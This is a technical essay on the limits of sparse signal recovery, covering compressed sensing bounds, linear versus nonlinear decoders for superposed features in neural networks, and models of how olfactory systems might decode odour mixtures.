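On a grid of m steps, a variable distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 takes log m bits to specify, so its dimension is 1. An on/off variable takes at most one bit however fine the grid is, so its dimension is 0. A variable that is zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1 falls in between. Specifying whether it is active takes 0.47 bits, and one time in ten its value takes another log m bits. On a grid of 1,024 steps the average is 1.47 bits, compared with 10 for the uniform variable, a ratio of 0.147. The ratio falls to 0.105 on a grid of 2¹⁰⁰ steps and approaches 0.1 as the grid gets finer. For any mixture of this kind, the dimension equals the probability of the continuous part.

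They proved that if M/N is above this dimension, there is a linear code whose probability of any error goes to zero as N grows. Below it, the probability of error goes to one. Random Gaussian directions reach the limit. Nonlinear encodings don't improve on it if the decoder is Lipschitz, meaning it magnifies a change in the activity by at most some fixed factor. For a sparse code with continuous values, the limit is M/N = p, which agrees with the counting argument.

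For on/off variables the limit is zero, which taken literally means that the number of neurons per variable can be arbitrarily small. One neuron can carry any number of these variables if their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because the binary digits of its activity then show which variables are on. Each additional variable requires one more digit of precision. The limit is zero only because, under the definition, the grid becomes infinitely fine before anything is counted.

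Counting bits gives a more useful bound. If each of 1,000 independent variables is on with probability 0.1, specifying them all takes 469 bits. That is more than 9 bits per neuron with 50 neurons and 47 with 10, close to the 53 significant bits in a standard 64-bit floating-point number. Wu and Verdú's construction also needs more precision when there are fewer neurons. Their bound on how much its decoder can magnify an error in the activity is about 4,900 for N/20 neurons and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for N/100. For continuous values, the bound also grows exponentially as M/N approaches p, though they left open whether a better decoder could avoid this.

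The theorem also assumes that the variables are independent. Dependence can lower the requirement. For example, if variables come in pairs that always have equal values, half of the numbers are redundant. Geiger and Koch (2017), in *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes*, extended the definition of information dimension to sequences of dependent variables by replacing the entropy of one variable with the entropy per variable of the whole sequence. They also showed that the limit for almost lossless compression and the limit for recovery by a particular method with almost zero distortion differ in general once variables depend on each other. The formula for independent variables may therefore be wrong for a code whose variables tend to occur together.

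### Possible in principle, out of reach in practice

Exhaustive search is too slow for large codes, so Krzakala and colleagues tried to reach the same limit with a faster method, a version of message passing. It replaces the fixed threshold with an estimate based on an assumed distribution of the variables, and it learns that distribution's parameters as it runs. If the assumed distribution is right, the estimates are better, so the interference shrinks faster and fewer neurons suffice. When 40% of the variables are active, with Gaussian values, L1 minimization needs an M/N of 0.75, their decoder needs 0.59, and the limit in principle is 0.40.

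When M/N is between 0.40 and 0.59, the activity determines the setting, but the decoder doesn't find it. To explain why, Krzakala and colleagues computed the total probability of all consistent settings at each distance from the true one. The true setting has the highest peak when M/N is above 0.40, but below 0.59 a second, lower peak appears at a large distance. The decoder starts far from the true setting, climbs this lower peak and stays there. They compare this to a supercooled liquid that turns into a glass because no crystal has begun to form. For an unstructured random matrix and continuous values, no efficient decoder is known for this range, but the analysis doesn't rule out a different kind of algorithm.

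To fix this, they changed the matrix. They split the variables and the neurons into blocks, coupled neighbouring blocks, and gave the first block extra neurons. The decoder solves the first block, which makes the second easier, and the solution spreads block by block through the rest. With 20 blocks the simulated decoder came close to the limit of M/N = p. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012) explain in *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* that this change does not help L1 minimization, because its shortfall comes from the sum of absolute values it minimizes and not from a false peak.

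The advantage over L1 minimization depends on the distribution the decoder assumes. With an unstructured matrix, a decoder that assumed Gaussian values did almost no better than L1 minimization when the active values were all +1 or −1. A wrong model does no harm in principle, but it can cancel the efficient decoder's advantage.

### Noise and small values

When the activity is noisy, x = As + noise, no decoder can recover continuous values exactly. Requiring an exact fit to the noisy activity causes further errors. In the colour code with red fully active, for example, the activity should be (1, 0). If noise changes it to (1, 0.05), L1 minimization has to reproduce the 0.05 and returns about (0.97, 0, −0.06), which includes a small negative blue value that was not in the input.

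The LASSO, a standard method in statistics, gives up the exact fit. It chooses the setting that minimizes

½|x − As|² + λ(|s₁| + … + |s_N|)

where |x − As|² is the squared distance between the observed activity and the activity that the setting would produce. The constant λ sets the price of activating a variable. For the noisy red above, λ = 0.1 gives (0.9, 0, 0). The LASSO has found the right active variable and removed the spurious one, but it has also lowered the value of red by 0.1. A λ below about 0.087 would let the blue back in. If blue's direction were perpendicular to red's and took the full 0.05 of noise, a λ of 0.05 would be enough to keep it out, so the overlap between directions makes the same noise more costly.

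Wu and Verdú measure robustness by noise sensitivity, the average squared error per variable divided by the variance of the noise. For the LASSO with the best λ, it stays finite exactly when M/N is above R, the noiseless L1 boundary. As the noise becomes small, the sensitivity tends to R/(M/N − R). With 10% of the variables active, R is 0.33, and the sensitivity is 1.9 at M/N = 0.5 and 4.6 at M/N = 0.4. For a decoder that knows the distribution, the limit is p/(M/N − p), or 0.25 and 0.33 at the same two ratios. This second formula rests on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that Wu and Verdú describe as heuristic, but they proved rigorously that the threshold lies at p.

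Krzakala and colleagues found that noise also shrinks the zone that message passing could not reach, and that enough noise eliminates it. This happens because the optimal decoder loses its advantage there.

Approximate sparsity behaves like noise. Suppose the inactive variables are not exactly zero but have small random values, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a code with random directions, N = 10,000 variables and M = 500 neurons, their combined contribution to each neuron has a standard deviation of about 0.045. This is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of a single inactive variable. The factor is √(N/M), so background activity is amplified more when a code represents more variables per neuron.

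Information dimension gives a very different limit in this case. If every variable has a continuous distribution, however narrow, none has any probability of being exactly zero, so the dimension is 1 and exact recovery takes as many neurons as variables. At a resolution coarser than 0.01, the same code looks sparse. The limit jumps from p to 1 because of values too small to matter, which makes it a poor description of any physical code. Noise sensitivity is the better guide because it allows for some error.

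Identifying which variables are active is harder than keeping the average error small, because a single mistake among N variables counts as failure. Martin Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* shows that, for independent Gaussian directions, the LASSO finds exactly the right set if M is above about 2K log(N − K) and the active values aren't too small relative to the noise. Below that threshold it fails. With 10,000 variables, the threshold is 184 neurons for 10 active variables, about twice the noiseless figure, and about 1,840 for 100, three times the noiseless figure. For 1,000 active variables it is about 18,200, which is more than the number of variables. The LASSO can still estimate the values of 1,000 active variables with a modest average error from 4,000 neurons, but it can't reliably identify which of the 10,000 were active.

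### The assumptions behind each limit

| Limit | Number active | Sign | Value distribution | Independence | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every setting, any decoder: M ≥ 2K | At most K | Optional, lowers M | Not used | Not used | None, unlimited precision |
| Every setting, L1 minimization | At most K | Optional, lowers M | Not used | Not used | Tolerates small values |
| Typical setting, L1 minimization | Share p | Optional, lowers M | Not used | Active set and signs independent of the directions | None |
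| Information dimension | Share p if values are continuous | Not used | Continuous or discrete | Variables independent of one another | None, or vanishingly small |
| Message passing with an assumed distribution | Share p | Through the distribution | Must be nearly right to gain much | Variables independent of one another and of the directions | Threshold given for none |
| Bounded error, LASSO | Share p | Optional, lowers M | Not used | Variables independent of one another and of the directions | Any level |
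| Correct active set, LASSO | Exactly K | Not used | Smallest active value must stand out from the noise | Gaussian directions, independent of the setting | Present |

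## How much does recovery depend on the decoder?

L1 minimization, message passing and the LASSO all use their estimates of some variables to improve their estimates of the others, usually over many steps. A neuron in the next layer of an artificial network has only one step, in which it computes a weighted sum of the activity, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Researchers who look for a feature in a trained network often use a linear probe, which is even simpler because it is just a weighted sum fitted to predict the feature. One of these decoders may recover a variable exactly when another cannot.

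### Linear encoding and linear reading

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activity is x = As. Linear accessibility means that each variable i has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x is close to sᵢ. Steering a network by adding a multiple of aᵢ to its activity relies on linear representation. A neuron in the next layer that responds to variable i relies on something close to linear accessibility.

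The colour code shows that values can be represented without being accessible. If no value is negative and at most two are above zero, the activity determines all three values. A decoder can find them by taking the dot product of the activity with each direction, subtracting the smallest of the three results from all of them, and multiplying the differences by 2/3. For red and green at full strength, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the decoder returns (1, 1, 0).

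No linear probe can do this, even if it only has to tell whether red is above one half. The settings (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1) produce the activities (0.1, 0.87) and (0.1, −0.87). The point halfway between them, (0.1, 0), is the activity when red is 0.1 and the other variables are zero. A weighted sum at the halfway point is the average of its values at the two ends, so a probe that exceeds its threshold for both settings with red at 0.6 also exceeds it when red is 0.1. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a flat boundary between two classes in the space of variables may not be flat in the space of activities.

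When there are more variables than neurons, a linear decoder cannot read all the variables exactly, even if only one is ever active. Exact reading would require bᵢ · aⱼ to be 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The N-by-N table of these dot products would then have rank N, but its rank cannot exceed M, because every entry is a dot product in M dimensions. In the colour code, the three arrows sum to zero, so each row of the table does too. The best linear decoder there reads an active variable of 1 as 2/3 and each of the others as −1/3.

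### Two variables on one axis

The smallest case has two on/off variables and one neuron. Shi and colleagues give the variables opposite signs, so that the activity is

x = s₁ − s₂

and suppose that each variable is on with probability p, independently of the other. A rectifying decoder estimates s₁ as ReLU(x) and s₂ as ReLU(−x). It is right when neither variable is on and when exactly one is. When both are on the activity is 0, and the decoder wrongly reports both as off. Each variable thus has an average squared error of p². A common way to score a decoder is the share of a variable's variance that it explains, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance. The variance here is p(1 − p), so the rectifying decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as p falls.

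The best linear decoder, even with an added constant, explains exactly half of the variance at every p. It estimates s₁ as p + x/2. The covariance of s₁ with x is p(1 − p) and the variance of x is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is always 1/2. Sparsity doesn't help because this decoder is wrong whenever either variable is on. For example, if only s₂ is on, the estimate for s₁ is p − 1/2 when the true value is 0. These errors become rarer as p falls, but so does the activity of s₁, so the ratio of the error to the variance of s₁ stays the same. The rectifying decoder errs only when both variables are on, which becomes rare much faster as p falls.

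| Chance p that a variable is on | Rectifying decoder | Best linear decoder | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 50% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 50% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 99% |

The last column is for a decoder that is given p and, when the activity is 0, returns the probability that both variables are on. At p = 0.5 this decoder and the best linear one are identical. Above p = 1/3 the linear decoder does better than the rectifying one, so whether a nonlinear decoder is better depends on the input distribution.

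Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call a feature non-linearly superposed if some decoder can recover it within a given tolerance but no linear decoder can. Shi and colleagues conclude that a linear probe's low score doesn't show that a feature is absent from the representation.

### Explained variance and correlated variables

The figure of one half is a special case of a general limit. If N variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear decoder of M neurons explains on average at most M/N of their variance, however sparse the variables are. For 10,000 variables and 500 neurons, the limit is 5%.

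A linear decoder can still identify which variables are active even when it estimates their values poorly. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 variables are active, each with a value of +1 or −1, and the directions are random. A plain dot product reads an inactive variable with a typical error of √(10/500), or 0.14. A variable that is active once in a thousand settings has a variance of only 0.001, so the average squared error is about 20 times the variance. Measured by explained variance, the decoder is far worse than always guessing zero. Yet if it counts a variable as active when the reading is above 0.6 or below −0.6, it finds exactly the right 10 in about four settings out of five. The results differ because explained variance compares the error with the variable's variance across all settings, which is tiny for a rare variable, while the threshold's accuracy depends on how large the error is relative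 to the variable's value when active.

Correlated variables can escape the M/N limit. In the colour code, suppose the three values always sum to 1. Then

sᵢ = (2/3)(aᵢ · x) + 1/3

holds exactly, so a linear decoder recovers every setting, including (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in which all three variables are active. Prieto and colleagues show that this is possible whenever the covariance matrix of the variables has rank at most M, given suitable directions. Each variable's interference is then proportional to its own value, so it adds to the signal. They trained small networks to compress 12 correlated variables. With fewer than six neurons, the networks with a ReLU learned the same circular arrangement as purely linear ones. With six to ten neurons, they switched to pairs of opposite directions, as in the one-axis code, and relied on the ReLU.

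A linear decoder of this kind is accurate only to the extent that the correlation it relies on holds. If the three colour values sum to 0 instead of 1, the formula still reads each of them as 1/3. In the text data that Prieto and colleagues compressed, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Vompa (2026) objects in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that a network may also have to represent "Christmas in July", and for such combinations the decoder has to control interference without help from familiar pairings.

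### One linear decoder for every sparse setting

Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons a linear decoder needs if it must work for every K-sparse setting, with values between −1 and 1. They allow any encoding matrix and any probes, and require the error on every variable to stay below a tolerance ε. For a fixed ε, a number of neurons proportional to K² log N is enough. They also prove that the number must be at least proportional to

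(K²/log K) · log(N/K)

provided that ε exceeds √5 · K^(3/2)/√N. The two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so the requirement is nearly quadratic in K, whereas for L1 minimization it is linear in K. As with L1 minimization, N can still grow exponentially with M if K stays fixed.

Their proof that K² log N neurons are enough uses random directions, with each weight either +1/√M or −1/√M, and uses each direction as its own probe. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then K active variables disturb any reading by at most Kμ, so an overlap below ε/K keeps the error below ε. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−Mμ²/2). There are about N²/2 pairs, so slightly more than 4 log N/μ² neurons make it likely that no pair does. Setting μ to ε/K gives 4K² log N/ε² neurons.

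The lower bound is harder to prove because the probes need not match the directions. Garg and colleagues construct codes in which the directions are all nearly parallel to one another, as are the probes, yet each variable's probe is nearly perpendicular to its own direction. They do this by adding one long vector to every direction and another to every probe, where the two added vectors are almost perpendicular. This increases the number of neurons needed by only a constant factor. A linear decoder can therefore work even when the directions are crowded. Whether it succeeds depends on the overlap between each variable's probe and the other variables' directions. If all the directions and probes have lengths close to 1, each probe has to lie close to its own direction, which rules out these codes.

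The lower-bound proof therefore uses the table of dot products bᵢ · aⱼ. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. The rank is at most M, so a code with too few neurons must have a large off-diagonal entry, meaning one above ε/K in absolute value. It takes K such entries in one row to push the error above ε, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every subset of about N/(4K) variables and find that each subset must contain an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some row to have at least 2K large entries. At least K of these have the same sign, and if the corresponding K variables are all fully active, their interference adds up to more than ε.

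The bound barely changes if the decoder may add a constant and apply a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues consider on/off variables and a decoder that reports a variable as on when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If K is below √N and the decoder must be right for every K-sparse setting, the number of neurons has the same lower bound. The result extends to any increasing function of the weighted sum, since such a function preserves the order of the sums and cannot separate cases that a threshold could not. This is compatible with the ReLU's success on one axis. The ReLU corrected the estimated values there, but a threshold of 1/2 on x is already enough to tell whether s₁ is on, provided the two variables are never on together.

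A standard sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units. Its encoder also computes one weighted sum per unit and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Vompa suggests that this simple encoder may explain why sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of features, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to badly learned directions.

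### One million variables, 100 of them active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap between nonlinear and linear recovery with N = 1,000,000 and K = 100. For nonlinear recovery, K log(N/K) is 100 × 9.21, or about 920 dimensions. For linear recovery, (K²/log K) · log(N/K) is (10,000/4.61) × 9.21, or about 20,000. They note that a typical language model has 4,096 dimensions per layer, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

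Both figures come from setting the unknown constants to one. The constants are known for L1 minimization, and they don't change the conclusion. Donoho and Tanner's formula for typical settings, M ≈ 2K log(N/M), gives about 1,300 neurons, and their guarantee for every setting requires roughly 3,000.

The linear figure is less certain. With these values of N and K, the theorem applies only if the tolerance ε is above 2.2. A decoder that always guesses zero is never off by more than 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to any useful decoder here. The guarantee from random directions doesn't help either, because it requires 2.2 million neurons for an error below 1/2, which is more than one per variable.

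A simpler argument gives a figure that holds for any N and K. For any table of rank M, the square of the sum of the diagonal is at most M times the sum of all the squared entries. If no error exceeds ε, then in the table of dot products bᵢ · aⱼ every diagonal entry is at least 1 − ε. The K largest other entries in each row have absolute values that sum to at most ε, so each of the remaining entries is at most ε/K. Rescaling every row to make its diagonal entry 1 and combining these limits gives

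M ≥ N / (1 + (ε/(1 − ε))² (1 + N/K²))

Linear recovery of every setting with 100 active variables requires about 9,800 neurons for an error of at most 1/2, and about 445,000 for an error of at most 0.1. With 4,096 neurons, every linear decoder has an error of at least 0.6 on some such setting. Barin-Pacela and colleagues are right that 4,096 is too few for linear recovery of every setting, but 20,000 is not a reliable estimate of the number required, because that number depends heavily on the error allowed.

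### A linear decoder for a given set of active variables

In a September 2026 preprint, Vompa proves that order K log N neurons are enough for a linear decoder under a different guarantee. The directions are random unit vectors, and each also serves as the probe for its variable. The set of active variables is fixed independently of the directions. Their values can follow any joint distribution between −1 and 1 that is also independent of the directions.

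The interference on a reading is then a sum of at most K random overlaps with mixed signs, so its typical size is about √(K/M). The probability that it exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−Mε²/(2K)). Requiring all N readings to be accurate at once multiplies this by N, so the chance of any error above ε is at most δ if

M ≥ (2K/ε²) · log(2N/δ)

This version leaves out noise. When there is noise, part of the tolerance has to cover it, and the noise the theorem permits shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N). In simulations with up to 4,096 variables and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that where failures were rare, their rates were close to a Gaussian approximation of this bound.

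The two results are compatible because they concern different guarantees. Garg and colleagues require one code that works for every set of K variables, whereas Vompa's theorem says that for any one set, nearly every random code works. Extending Vompa's guarantee to all sets at once would mean multiplying the probability of failure by the number of sets, whose logarithm is about K log(N/K). This would change the requirement from K times log N to K times K log(N/K), which is quadratic in K again. Vompa notes that fixing the set avoids this increase.

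A code can easily read almost every set of active variables accurately and still fail on some sets. With a million variables, 100 of them active, an error below 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's bound gives about 15,300 neurons. Suppose we take a random code of that size, pick any variable i, and activate the 100 other variables whose directions have the largest positive overlaps with that of i. These overlaps average about 0.03 each, so variable i reads about 3.2 although its true value is 0. A set chosen without regard to the directions almost never produces an error close to this size.

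| Decoder | Settings it must handle | Neurons for N = 1,000,000 and K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 minimization | Every setting, constant set to one | 920 |
| L1 minimization | Typical settings, known constant | About 1,300 |
| Linear, error below 1/2 | A given active set, 99% of random codes | About 15,300 is enough |
| Linear | Every setting, constant set to one | 20,000 |
| Linear, error at most 1/2 | Every setting | At least 9,800 |

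A linear decoder needs far fewer neurons if a few mistakes are acceptable. Suppose a million on/off variables are each assigned a random direction across M = 4,096 neurons. With 100 variables on, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.7 then misses about three of the 100 and wrongly reports about four others. A network that can tolerate these errors might use such a code, even though a linear decoder fails badly on some settings.

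Vompa's guarantee assumes the same independence as Donoho and Tanner's result for typical settings, and a trained network may not satisfy that assumption. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

### More than one step

Some decoders fall between a single weighted sum and full L1 minimization, and take a few steps. Matching pursuit, a greedy method like the one that Bruckstein and colleagues analysed, adds one variable at a time. Iterative hard thresholding estimates all the variables at once, keeps the K largest, and uses the residual to correct the estimate. Each step is linear apart from the selection, but there is less interference in later steps because earlier ones have removed some of it. Neural circuits could run such a decoder through repeated exchanges between neurons.

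In 2025 Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into a sparse autoencoder, and Vompa did the same with iterative hard thresholding. Vompa then trained both kinds and an ordinary one-step autoencoder on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B and the image model CLIP, with 32 active units and four times as many units as dimensions. Replacing the language model's activations with their reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.100 for the one-step autoencoder and by 0.041 for matching pursuit with 32 steps. Iterative thresholding did worse than the one-step autoencoder, raising the loss by 0.125 with 8 steps and 0.132 with 16. On the image model, all the multi-step versions did better than the one-step autoencoder. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large values in the language model's activations, which matching pursuit removes first. The experiment measures how well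 each autoencoder reconstructs the activations, not whether it recovers the right features, because the true features of these models are unknown.

### The limit on every decoder

A decoder cannot distinguish two settings that produce identical activity, such as "both off" and "both on" for two variables on one axis, however many steps it takes. It can only choose which answer to return, and the best choice depends on how often each setting occurs. A better decoder can make better use of the differences that the encoding preserves.

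The input distribution can therefore matter more than the decoder. Suppose each of the two variables is on 10% of the time. If they are never on together, the rectifying decoder recovers both exactly. If they are independent, the rectifying decoder explains 89% of the variance, and no decoder explains noticeably more. If they are always on together, the activity is always 0, so no decoder can do better than guessing the average.

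## Do brains use sparse recovery?

Researchers have applied these limits most directly to smell, because there are far fewer types of odor receptor than odorants. Each receptor neuron typically carries one type of receptor, and most types respond to many odorants. All neurons with the same receptor type send their signals to the same glomerulus, a small knot of connections in the olfactory bulb or, in insects, the antennal lobe. The number of receptor types therefore corresponds to M, and the number of odorants to N. The signals then fan out to a much larger population of neurons, in the piriform cortex in mammals and the Kenyon cells in insects.

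### Ten thousand odorants and fifty receptors

The usual counts are 10,000 odorants and 500 human, 1,000 mouse and 50 fly receptor types. The odorant count is the least certain, though *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* (Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2022) puts the human receptor count nearer 300. In a related dispute, Bushdid and colleagues estimated in 2014 that people can tell more than a trillion odours apart, and Gerkin and Castro replied in 2015 that the number is still unknown. That dispute is mostly about mixtures, whereas N counts single odorants.

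An error in N has little effect on recovery. With a million odorants instead of 10,000, the typical L1 boundary for 10 active nonnegative values rises only from 84 receptor types to about 160. The number of active odorants matters much more, and food odours typically contain between 3 and 40 kinds of molecule. With 10,000 odorants, the same boundary implies that a mouse could recover about 240 active odorants, a human with 500 receptor types about 90 (or 50 with 300 types), and a fruit fly about five. These figures are optimistic because they assume noiseless, linear receptors with random sensitivities. Even under these assumptions, a fly could not recover many food odours by L1 minimization unless far fewer than 10,000 odorants mattered to it.

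### Decoding in one step

In *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System*, Zhang and Sharpee proposed a decoder that uses no optimization. They treat each odorant as present or absent and each glomerulus as on or off. A glomerulus turns on if the odour contains at least one odorant that it responds to. The next layer has one neuron for each odorant. Each neuron receives input from exactly the glomeruli that respond to its odorant, and it fires only if all of them are on.

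This decoder never misses an odorant that activates at least one glomerulus, but it can report an odorant that is absent. Suppose that each glomerulus responds to each odorant with probability q, and that K odorants are present. A glomerulus rules out an absent odorant if it responds to that odorant but to none of the K present ones, which has probability q(1 − q)^K. A false report occurs when none of the M glomeruli does this, so its probability is about

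(1 − q(1 − q)^K)^M

The best value of q is 1/(K + 1). At that value, with 10,000 odorants, 500 glomeruli and 15 odorants present, the decoder makes about 0.06 false reports per mixture. The number of glomeruli it needs grows as K log(N/K), as for L1 minimization, and is about twice the number of bits needed to specify which odorants are present. The guarantee is for random mixtures, so the decoder could still get some particular mixtures wrong.

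Zhang and Sharpee compared this decoder with the LASSO for 1,000 odorants and 500 glomeruli. Their decoder had the smaller error when very few odorants were present. The LASSO did better on odours with more odorants, but it took more iterations as the number of odorants grew. Limiting the LASSO to five iterations made it much worse on the sparsest odours.

The model predicts that the share of glomeruli that respond to an odorant should match the share that provide input to a Kenyon cell. Measurements in fruit flies and locusts agree with this. In fruit flies, about 9% of glomeruli respond strongly to an odorant, and a Kenyon cell receives input from 6.5% to 12.5% of them. In locusts, both figures are about half. Zhang and Sharpee then set the share equal to 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of components in an odour, and concluded that flies are adapted to odours of about 10 components, mice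 to about 20 and locusts to one. They inferred these values of K rather than measuring them, and the inference holds only if evolution has tuned the wiring to the model's optimum.

The model's error formula implies that the fly can't be using this decoder to identify the components of odours at the inferred sparsity, although its wiring may have the predicted proportions. With 50 glomeruli and 10 odorants present, the decoder falsely reports about one in six of the absent odorants. That is about 1,600 false reports among 10,000 odorants, and among 100 odorants it is still about 14, compared with 10 correct reports. With the mouse's 1,000 glomeruli, false reports would be negligible for odours with 20 components.

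### Recovery from measured receptors

Krishnamurthy and colleagues took measured sensitivities from earlier recordings of 24 types of fly receptor neuron responding to 110 single odorants. They assumed that the response to a mixture is the sum of the responses to its components, which is reasonable if the receptors are far from saturation. They then simulated mixtures of K odorants with values drawn between 0 and 2, and decoded them by L1 minimization. The decoder succeeded on 67% of mixtures with five or fewer components, of which about 100 million are possible.

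The test was fairly lenient. A decoding counted as a failure only if its average squared error exceeded 0.01. Over 110 odorants that allows a total squared error of 1.1, so a decoder could miss an odorant with a value of 1 and still pass. The paper reports that its findings held for other thresholds. The result is also close to the theoretical prediction, since the typical L1 boundary for 24 Gaussian measurements of 110 variables is about six active variables.

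Comparisons between matrices are more informative than the success rate. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues scrambled the fly's sensitivities across odorants and receptors, performance didn't change. Random Gaussian sensitivities did slightly better than the fly's, and a matrix in which each receptor responded to only five odorants did much worse. Recovery therefore seems to depend on the overall spread of sensitivities, not on which receptor responds to which odorant. Weak responses also helped, since keeping only the strongest 20% to 30% of responses preserved most of the accuracy, but keeping fewer lost a lot of it.

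### When the encoding matrix changes

Real receptors do saturate, and the linear model ignores this. Kadakia and Emonet (2019), in *Front-end Weber-Fechner gain control enhances the fidelity of combinatorial odor coding*, asked what saturation does to recovery. Their receptors have ion channels that open when odorants bind. Let c be the fraction of a receptor's channels that are open in a background odour of concentration b. A small rise Δ in the concentration then changes c by about

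c(1 − c)Δ/b

If the background opens nearly all the channels, 1 − c is close to zero and the receptor hardly responds to anything new. Its row of the encoding matrix is then nearly zero, so the code effectively has one fewer neuron.

Fly receptor neurons avoid this by adapting. Feedback returns c to a fixed level within about a quarter of a second, so the response depends on the relative change Δ/b. Experimenters have measured this relationship, the Weber–Fechner law, in flies. Kadakia and Emonet simulated 50 receptor types and 150 odorants, only a few of them present at a time, and used L1 minimization to decode new odours against a background. They counted an odour as correctly decoded if the estimate for every present odorant was within 25% of its true value and the estimate for every absent one was below 10% of a typical concentration. As the background became more complex, accuracy fell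 almost to zero without adaptation but much less with it. They attributed the difference to the adapted encoding matrices coming closer to satisfying restricted isometry.

Adaptation also changes the encoding matrix with the background, so the same pattern of activity can correspond to different odours after different backgrounds. Kadakia and Emonet gave their decoder the background concentration. When the odour fluctuated, the decoder needed a memory of at least the last quarter of a second for adaptation to help. Kadakia and Emonet state that nobody knows whether flies perform compressed sensing, and they use it mainly to measure how much odour information the receptors preserve. Adaptation helped in a different test too, which used 2,500 simulated Kenyon cells and a linear classifier. The classifier correctly named more than 85% of odours from a set of 1,000 with both adaptation and inhibition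 between glomeruli, and about 65% without adaptation.

### Optimizing for an input distribution

Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding*, used no decoder. They simulated odours with 1 to 100 components, typically 10, in which a few odorants were common, most were rare, and some tended to occur together. They then adjusted the receptor sensitivities to maximize a stand-in for the mutual information between odour and activity, which is how much observing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They used a stand-in because estimates of mutual information are unreliable in so many dimensions.

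With parameters matched to the fly larva, which has 21 receptor types, the optimized sensitivities resembled measured ones. They spanned about six orders of magnitude, and most receptors responded to many odorants. Broad tuning therefore emerged even though the optimization did not require a decoder to recover the components. Further optimizations, done one layer at a time, also favoured neurons that each carry one receptor type and glomeruli that each collect signals from one type of neuron.

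The optimum depends on the input distribution as well as on a limit on K. Common odorants received a wider range of sensitivities than rare ones. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues point out that an animal may need to detect a rare toxin or pheromone very well, which their objective would not account for. They also caution that classical compressed sensing is hard to apply to such receptors because it assumes linear measurements.

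| Model | Assumed sparsity | Decoder | Measured | Modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sharpee | K odorants present, about 10 for flies and 20 for mice | One threshold unit per odorant | Shares of responding and connected glomeruli | Sensitivities, mixtures, decoding |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Main result for at most 5 of 110 | L1 minimization | Responses of 24 receptor types to single odorants | Responses to mixtures, Kenyon cells, decoding |
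| Kadakia and Emonet | A few of 150 | L1 minimization, then a linear classifier | Adaptation law, spread of sensitivities | Mixtures, Kenyon cells, decoding |
| Fernández del Castillo and colleagues | Typically 10, from 1 to 100 | None | Larval sensitivities, for comparison | Odour statistics, optimization |

### Mice and people with mixtures

Rokni, Hemmelder and colleagues (2014) came closer than any of these models to testing whether an animal can recover the components of an odour. In *An olfactory cocktail party*, they trained mice to detect target odorants in mixtures drawn at random from a pool of 16, so the background varied unpredictably from trial to trial. Earlier experiments had used the same mixtures over many trials, which allowed an animal to learn each mixture as a whole. The mice learned the task easily, but their performance dropped steadily as the number of background odorants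 increased (Harvard Gazette, *Sense of scents*, 2014). Performance also depended on how much the activity patterns of the target and the background overlapped (*State-dependent representations of mixtures by the olfactory bulb*, 2022).

The decline was steady, whereas compressed sensing predicts an abrupt failure at its boundary. This experiment could hardly have found such a failure, because it had far more neurons than variables. The pool had 16 odorants, and a mouse has about 1,000 receptor types. Unless the 16 activity patterns happened to be linearly dependent, a linear decoder could in principle have read every mixture, however many odorants it contained. The decline more likely came from noise, saturation, or a simple decoder that doesn't cancel interference. The effect of overlap fits the last of these well.

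People do worse at naming the odorants in a mixture than at detecting a target odorant. According to *The perception of odor objects in everyday life* (2014), people can hardly identify more than three or four odorants in a mixture of up to eight. *Detection of odorants in odour mixtures among healthy people and patients* (2025) found that people can detect a given target in a mixture of up to eight. Both numbers are far below the 50 to 90 that the receptor counts would allow, so the number of receptor types is probably not what limits people in these tasks. The 2025 study suggests several reasons why mice might do better, including their larger number of receptor types and many days of training.

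Other theories also account for a decline in performance as mixtures grow. In primacy coding, only the receptor types that respond first determine an odour's identity. *Primacy coding facilitates effective odor discrimination when receptor sensitivities are tuned* (2019) compared such a model with the human and mouse data on detecting a target among many odorants. Krishnamurthy and colleagues expect complex mixtures to distinguish between the theories, because a code that keeps only the strongest responses carries much less information about such mixtures. They suggest varying the number of odorants, the number of components and the overlap between mixtures, and testing animals with reduced sets of receptors. Testing the sparsity limit itself would require more possible odorants than receptor types, which is easiest to arrange in flies.

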